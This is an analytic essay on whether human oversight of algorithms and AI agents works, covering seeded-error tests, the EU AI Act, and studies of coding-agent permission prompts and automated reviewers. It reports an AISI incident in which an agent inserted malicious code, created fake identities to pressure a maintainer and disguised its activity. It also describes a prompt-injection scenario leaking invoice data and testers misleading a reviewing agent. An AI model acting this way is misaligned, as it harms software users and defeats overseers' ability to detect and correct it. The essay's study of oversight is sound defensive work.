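Seeding known errors among the recommendations, and telling reviewers whether they caught them, gives reviewers more reason to check and supplies the feedback they lack. For the earlier reviewer who believed that her algorithm was 98.5% accurate, adding one seeded error per 100 recommendations would raise the expected gain per check from 0.015 to about 0.025, enough to justify an effort of 0.02. This assumes that she receives as much credit for catching a seeded error as for catching a real one. But seeding does not lower her override threshold,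 so she may recognize a seeded error and still accept the recommendation to avoid blame.

*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The value of this oversight depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and every disagreement became an override, the experts would correct 44 errors and spoil 90 correct outputs. They would do more good than harm only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. Feedback therefore needs to cover false alarms as well as missed errors.

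In *EduPanel*, experts revised their own ratings at similar rates after seeing planted errors (21%) and correct outputs (17%). A test that uses planted errors should therefore record separately whether reviewers notice an error and what they finally decide. *EduPanel* measured how well experts detected errors, not whether feedback improved their later performance.

### Adding a second reviewer who does not see the recommendation

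A second reviewer who never sees the algorithm's answer has to work out her own, and she has no reason to fear overriding the algorithm. This addresses both the threshold for overriding and the effort put into review, but it takes a second person's time.

It makes sense to send her the cases where the algorithm is unsure. Her disagreements are more likely to be right where the algorithm is less accurate, as in the earlier example of a failing algorithm.

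In breast screening, two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and the programme has a procedure for settling disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a less independent arrangement, in which the second radiologist saw the marks that an AI or another radiologist had made. Second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong (5%). They corrected a larger share of false alarms (49%) than of missed cancers (38%).

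Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. This takes far fewer resources than blind review. But the study had only four second readers and no blind group, and 85 of its 220 women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

With blind review, someone still has to settle disagreements between the reviewer and the algorithm. That person may face the usual penalty for overriding the algorithm, but can point to a colleague who independently reached a different answer.

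## Does a legal duty to keep a human in charge secure real oversight?

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to have human overseers who can override them. Overseers may rarely use this power if their employers make overriding burdensome, and the Act does little to prevent that.

### What European law requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in products such as medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

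The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists what those people must be able to do: understand what the system can and cannot do, read its output properly, watch for automation bias in themselves, and reject a recommendation or shut the system down. Under Article 26, the deployer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a brain-scan tool, the software company designs the screen on which a radiologist dismisses a flag, while the hospital chooses the radiologist and sets her working conditions.

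An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts automated decisions instead of prescribing how people should oversee them. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Read literally, the article lets an organization avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every decision without looking at it.

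In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this applies even when the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organization could meet the AI Act's oversight duties while its decisions still count as automated under the GDPR.

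The SCHUFA test is promising because it covers how people use a score as well as their formal powers. But it concerns the score's influence, not whether reviewers correct errors. Suppose 10 of a lender's 1,000 scores are wrong. Employees who override only those 10 follow the score 99% of the time. Employees who override 100 scores at random follow it 90% of the time, so they look more independent, but they correct about one error and wrongly reject about 99 correct scores. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British guidance on the GDPR raises a similar problem by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

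### Later deadlines and unfinished guidelines

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, were originally due on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

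The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late. It also weakens the general duty to train staff in Article 4 of the Act. Organizations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The change does not affect the specific requirements for overseers in Article 26.

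Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. They are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do. Comments on the draft closed on 23 June, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported no clear date for a final version.

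Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). A company therefore can't avoid the oversight duties just by having a person approve the output.

A system that would otherwise count as high-risk may be exempt under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act if it poses no significant risk. One example is a system that checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much even on a system meant only to support them, and that providers decide whether the exemption applies, without prior review by a regulator. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 that providers must still register exempt systems in an EU database, which should at least make the exemption easier to monitor.

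### Why the power to override may go unused

Suppose two benefits offices use the same algorithm and both appear to comply with the Act. One doesn't penalize overrides, while the other investigates staff whose overrides prove mistaken. In the earlier 1,000-case example, such an investigation counts as a penalty of 8, and checking a case counts as a loss of 0.02 to the reviewer.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
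|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer in place | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer can override the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer has read a warning about automation bias | Yes | Yes |
| Errors corrected, out of 100 | 65 | 0 |
| Right recommendations spoiled, out of 900 | 25 | 0 |

An inspector who checks only the first three rows would rate the offices equally. Bauer argues that regulators can observe whether an organization has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can really override the system. This seems a little too pessimistic, since an inspector could ask for the results of seeded-error tests. But Article 14's list of abilities does not include a minimum catch rate, so an organization could have little reason to run them.

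*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that reviewers might not override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. It also reports that some local managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A caseworker in such an office could be complying because of a risk to her manager that she might never see directly.

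The EDPS also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because targets put volume ahead of accuracy. Unlike a penalty on overriding, such targets put employees at a disadvantage for taking time to check, even if they end up approving the notice.

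A ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with Article 26, which requires reviewers to have authority. Discouraging overrides with extra paperwork or a manager's displeasure is less clearly a breach, because reviewers keep their authority but have a reason not to use it. A court could perhaps read the requirement to give reviewers "support" as protecting them from penalties for reasonable overrides, but the text does not say so.

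### Who is responsible for automation bias?

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find nothing in its legislative history that explains why it mentions only automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier first criticize the Act for putting responsibility in the wrong place. Only providers have an explicit duty to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control other likely causes, such as workload, training and how they hold staff accountable. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control, although the article does not mention automation bias.

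They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. A warning might help a reviewer who trusts the system too much, but it would do little about compliance bias, because a reviewer who already thinks a recommendation is wrong does not need a reminder that it could be. Her override threshold stays the same unless her employer changes the penalties or the paperwork.

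The duty would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that measures to raise awareness had failed, but awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias. A reviewer who accepts a false brain-scan flag may have found the scan ambiguous. The regulator would usually need evidence from many decisions or an experiment that recreates the reviewer's working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision.

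Even with good records, people may disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers a selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the reviewer may reasonably judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not require her to use the provider's formula. If she accepts the recommendation, an expert would struggle to say whether she was right or had missed an error.

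A duty that focuses on over-reliance could also encourage too many overrides. A provider might protect itself by filling the screen with doubts about the system's output, while the deployer and the people affected suffer the consequences of mistaken overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they value human autonomy. Encouraging more overrides would lead to worse decisions by the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm.

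They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including other biases, and that deployers as well as providers follow it. They say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but doubt that the EU will require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. Because the standards are delayed, there is time to add this reference to research. It would help with compliance bias only if "research" included studies of penalties and paperwork, which are not cognitive biases.

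Bauer looks to contracts for evidence that oversight works. A firm selling AI-assisted work could promise to pay clients when its human backup fails, which would cost firms with poor oversight more. But if clients can prove only half of these failures, the firm must promise twice the loss for clients to break even on average, and courts may refuse to enforce more than the actual loss. Bauer's argument is a theoretical model with assumed values for how courts behave, so it mainly shows why a market solution may be difficult.

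### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks the problem goes deeper than enforcement. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments defend the use of risky algorithms by promising that a person will correct their mistakes.
2. People cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise therefore leaves much of the risk in place.
4. It still reassures the public, courts and politicians, so agencies adopt algorithms they ought to improve or reject.
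5. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and software companies can blame the employee who was supposed to prevent it.

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court decisions and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green found no policy that requires testing people and the algorithm together before use.

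Green's argument depends mostly on its second step. He cites studies in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice, and did not reliably improve with training or explanations. His claim that the vast majority of evidence supports this now looks somewhat too strong. The Dane County judge appears to have avoided needless cash bail that the tool would have imposed, and Zalando's managers made some profitable overrides. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. But his argument doesn't require oversight to fail everywhere, because a law that assumes oversight works will still leave people unprotected in the places where it doesn't.

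*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016) is Green's main example of the fourth step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court recognized concerns about the tool's errors and biases, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, and its use then needs a better defence than the claim that judges can ignore it.

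The case shows a court using human discretion to justify an algorithm, but not what the court would have done if it had doubted that discretion. It might have banned the tool, demanded a better one, or allowed it anyway. It is therefore plausible that oversight policies cause agencies to adopt bad algorithms, but the effect is hard to measure.

Green adds that even perfect error correction would not justify every algorithm. For example, some critics object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance. A reviewer who removed every false match would not answer that objection and might even make the system harder to oppose.

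### The moral crumple zone

The fifth step draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not made the decision to buy the system.

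This kind of blame should reduce compliance bias, because it punishes people for accepting an error, but the effect can be small because accepted errors often stay hidden. In the general threshold, (1 + D) ÷ (2 + D + E), a penalty E for wrongly accepting a recommendation offsets a penalty D for wrongly overriding one. Suppose each mistaken override brings a penalty of 8, while an accepted error brings the same penalty only if someone discovers it, which happens one time in 20. The expected value of E is then 0.4, which lowers the threshold from 90% to only 87%.

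A reviewer can therefore have good reason to comply in almost every case and still be blamed for a disaster. Punishing her does little to change her colleagues' incentives, because they know that most accepted errors are never discovered. It may also reduce pressure on the managers who could change the penalty for overriding.

### Testing oversight before using an algorithm

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify both the algorithm and the human review before using either in high-stakes decisions. He doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone.

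The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the algorithm deserves trust and how much the decision needs individual judgement:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
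| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show that they do so successfully. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the tool, followed by monitoring once it is in use. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

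This would move the burden of proof to the people who choose the algorithm. But a laboratory trial can easily leave out compliance bias. A reviewer who corrects many errors in a trial without penalties may stop checking once the agency starts investigating mistaken overrides. A useful trial would have to include the same forms, audits and time pressure as the real job.

Green also says researchers should evaluate requirements for written justification and supervisor approval of overrides. These requirements can deter good overrides as well as bad ones, so an evaluation would need to count the algorithm's errors that reviewers accept.

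Requiring proof delays good algorithms as well as bad ones. In the city where most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, waiting for evidence that human review works could have meant keeping a less accurate system. Green replies that agencies can reform a decision process without buying an algorithm.

### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

People also defend human review for reasons other than correcting errors. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. A caseworker can recognize a situation that an algorithm's designers never considered when they fixed its rules. On this view, a person deserves to have someone judge her circumstances, even if a formula would make slightly fewer mistakes overall.

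Human review can also make a decision easier to contest. In the Mercedes case, the State could challenge the judge's reasoning and a higher court could send the matter back to him. The EDPS wants people affected by automated decisions to receive explanations good enough to challenge the outcome. A challenge lets them supply facts that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer had.

A reviewer who hears an appeal may also have more reason to look for an error. Suppose that overriding a decision carries a flat penalty of 0.85, that checking one takes effort equivalent to 0.02 and always reveals the truth, and that 10% of all decisions are wrong. A routine check would gain her only 0.015 on average, so she wouldn't make it. If 40% of appealed decisions are wrong, a check gains her 0.06 and becomes worthwhile. Appeals can therefore correct errors even where routine review has stopped.

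However, appeals help only the people who make them. If one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, at most 10% of the errors will be corrected. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get one.

Compliance bias also weakens these other benefits. A caseworker who accepts an unemployed person's profile to avoid trouble has not based the decision on her own judgement, and any reasons she records may hide why she accepted it. The person can hold her responsible, although she did not make overriding the profile so unattractive. Human review can still be worth having for fairness or accountability, but only if reviewers can disagree without serious consequences.

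## Does human approval provide a real check on more capable AI systems?

AI agents now write software, run commands and send files, and many ask a person's permission before a risky step. Approving such a request is like accepting a recommendation, and refusing it is an override. In one large test, people refused only about one dangerous command in seven. Fear of the consequences of refusing probably explains little of that result, but the threshold argument still helps explain why approval gets harder as AI improves.

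### Why better AI is harder to oversee

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so a reviewer's doubts are more often mistaken. Suppose a reviewer doubts 60% of wrong recommendations and 3% of right ones. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, her doubts are justified about 69% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, they are justified about 17% of the time, even though she is just as good at spotting errors.

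She therefore needs stronger evidence before she overrides. The strength of a warning sign is how many times more often it appears in wrong recommendations than in right ones, which is 20 in this example. If a share e of recommendations is wrong and a mistaken override brings a penalty D, the earlier threshold formula implies that she should override only if

strength > (1 + D) × (1 − e) ÷ e.

The penalty multiplies a requirement that is already growing. In the 1,000-case example, 15% of the errors were unmistakable, 20% showed a warning sign of strength 36, 30% showed one of strength 13.5, and the rest showed only weaker signs. The table uses the same figures but assumes that errors are rarer.

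| Recommendations that are wrong | Strength needed, no penalty | Catch rate, no penalty | Strength needed, D = 1 | Catch rate, D = 1 | Corrections lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 65% | 18 | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 19 | 35% | 38 | 15% | 57% |
| 1% | 99 | 15% | 198 | 15% | 0% |

When the error rate halves, the same penalty removes a larger share of the corrections. At an error rate of 1%, however, it removes none, because the reviewer already catches only unmistakable errors. But a more capable system probably makes fewer such errors. If she could no longer detect the 15% of errors that are unmistakable, then at the 5% error rate she would catch 20% of errors with no penalty and none with a penalty of 1.

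Rarer errors also make checking less worthwhile. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer who faces no penalty prevents a net 0.012 errors per case by checking. If she still counts the effort of a check as equal to 0.02 errors, she stops checking.

Greater output has a similar effect. A reviewer with five hours for 100 pieces of work can spend three minutes on each. If the AI produces 300, she must either spend one minute on each or leave most of them unread.

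Higher stakes reduce the evidence needed to justify refusing an action. If a dangerous action does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the evidence needed to refuse is 1,000 times weaker than if the two harms were equal. A person who bore the consequences would refuse on slight suspicion, even if only one action in 1,000 was dangerous. In practice, the person approving may not bear the consequences, or may not think about them by the fiftieth request of the day.

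### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

To find out how often people miss dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

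| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so the testers added almost nothing to the automated check.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

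Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it says that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not say how many safe commands the testers refused, so readers can get a catch rate from the experiment but cannot calculate an error-correcting value.

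Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

People do much better in studies where harmful requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under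 time pressure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| Study | Harmful requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |

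The studies differ in too many ways for rarity to be the only explanation. Yan described each action in plain language, for example, and the game warned players about threats. But dangerous requests are presumably rare in real work, which makes it closer to Anthropic's test on that point.

The higher catch rates also came with false alarms. Players of the game blocked a harmless command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. They did best with obviously destructive commands, missing only 12%. They missed 65% of the attacks behind one innocent-looking command, "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, even though the game displayed the malicious script just above the prompt. If more capable systems make fewer blatant errors, a larger share of their remaining errors may look innocent, as this command did.

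### Is this compliance bias?

Refusing a permission prompt seldom exposes a user to blame. It mainly delays the work, because the agent stops or has to look for another route. That delay could produce some compliance bias. But there is no obvious reason for the delay to be longer at the fiftieth prompt than at the first, so it does not readily explain why the catch rate fell during sessions.

Reading the prompts is probably the greater burden, and careful users have to do it whether they approve or refuse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Of the 107 survey participants who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default.

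People also seem to check requests less carefully when the stakes are low. About three-quarters of those 107 said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees relaxed when the agent was working in a sandbox. Approving quickly there can be reasonable, because a sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits the damage the agent can do.

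Misplaced trust is a less convincing explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents. The developers who knew of a problem had reason to be wary, but most of them still often approved actions without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some actions without close review (61% versus 67%).

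Compliance bias could still matter where an employer rewards speed. Refusing a command sets back a developer who has a target for finished work, and a colleague who holds up a code change may annoy its author. None of these studies isolates that effect. A direct test would show everyone the same prompts but vary the consequence of refusing. For example, after a refusal, the agent could continue immediately for some people and pause for ten minutes for others.

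### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code also presents plans for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of them. Rejecting a plan interrupts the agent too, so dislike of interruption can't fully explain why users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests.

The two rates measure different things. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, so many of these rejections may not correct an error. But users can judge a plan against what they want, which they know well. To judge a command, they often have to decide whether a line of code is safe, and the answer may depend on files they have not seen.

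Hossain and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

The researchers showed each participant one of four approval screens. The third and fourth contained the same facts, but the fourth combined them into a statement of what the action would do.

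| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's original instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each screen. Even so, the rise from 45% to 76% suggests that people do not approve purely out of habit.

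The best screen took twice as long to use as the ordinary prompt, which is a serious drawback for someone who sees dozens of prompts a day. Better screens also do not solve the problem that unsafe requests are rare. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people refused requests at the same rates as in the study, they would refuse nearly 190 safe requests for every unsafe one. They would probably become less careful long before that.

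Asking people to decide in advance did not help in Yan's study. One group could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that was asked about every action.

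### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these weaknesses get worse with use. A person working with an agent is trying to finish a task and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow, so its user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Relying on shortcuts can also make people lose skills, as in the colonoscopy study.

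Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they point out that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts. Their remedies include rotating staff, having them regularly work without AI, and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from the output.

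The argument is plausible, but its long-term claim lacks direct evidence. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but a break might restore their performance. To show that oversight itself erodes people's abilities, researchers would have to test the same overseers over months. Experienced users may also be adapting by replacing step-by-step approval with more selective supervision. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which these users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

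*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test of what happens when output outgrows review. It covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% were labeled as AI-written.

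| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Combined with the percentages, this growth implies that roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before received a human comment and about four times as many received none. People were doing more real reviewing in total, but it covered a smaller share of the changes.

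Despite this, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues also found no sign that bug fixes disproportionately followed AI-written changes. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and so against the more alarming versions of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. They are weaker evidence about slow or rare damage, because reversals miss many defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

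The results also don't show that human approval was protecting the company. If quality held up while human review declined, the AI's code may have been good enough, the automated reviewers may have caught its errors, or the missing human reviews may never have prevented many reversals. However, the people who still reviewed changes did not approve AI-written ones automatically. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to approve after the first review.

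Review has become less common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate stayed steady over time. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said reviewing is slow partly because an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so they have to review everything again.

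### When a human reviewer stopped an AI

Human reviewers sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge when they had internet access and some of the developers' safeguards were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

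The maintainer was in a much better position than Anthropic's testers because he or she knew the project, had a stake in keeping it safe and gained nothing from the agent finishing its task. The default was also different, since a stranger's code stays out of a project until the maintainer accepts it. Doing nothing was therefore safe, and the agent had to use social pressure to make refusal unpleasant. This attempt to create compliance bias failed.

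A single case can't show how often people catch this kind of activity. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent. Its staff discovered the activity only because security monitoring had flagged unusual network traffic.

### What automated checks solve and what they leave to people

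Automated checks deal well with volume and fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second agent reviews any action that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The second agent approves 713 and refuses seven. The coding agent finds a safer route in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three. The user therefore answers three requests instead of 720 and can give each one much more attention.

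Fear of displeasing a supervisor doesn't affect an automated check, but its developers still have to decide how readily it should block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an early version with two stages. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second, more careful stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about one more dangerous action per 10,000 actions, but it would also block about 800 more safe ones. Anthropic chose the two-stage version, which interrupts users less. A developer's aversion to interruptions can therefore weaken an automated check too, though the developer makes the trade-off once and can measure it.

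The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Each case was an action that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Asking the user is often the only way to find out what they meant. Anthropic still advises users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

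It makes less sense to have people approve everything an automated check has already passed. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the check stops 89% of them, only about 0.1% of the remaining actions are dangerous. Under the earlier formula, a reviewer with no penalty would need evidence about nine times as strong as before to justify a refusal. People are likely to add more by deciding the cases the check refuses or flags as unclear, and by auditing a random sample of the rest, including seeded errors.

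Automated checks also have weaknesses that matter more as agents become more capable. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewing agent into approving commands it should have referred to the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not protect against an AI that deliberately hides its aims, because such an AI could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Checks work better when they rely on a record of what the agent did instead of the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of test runs in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5%.

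People also have to decide beforehand what an agent can reach. After its incident, AISI began adding tighter controls on internet access to its hacking tests. Unlike an approval prompt, a blocked connection works even if nobody notices that a request is dangerous.
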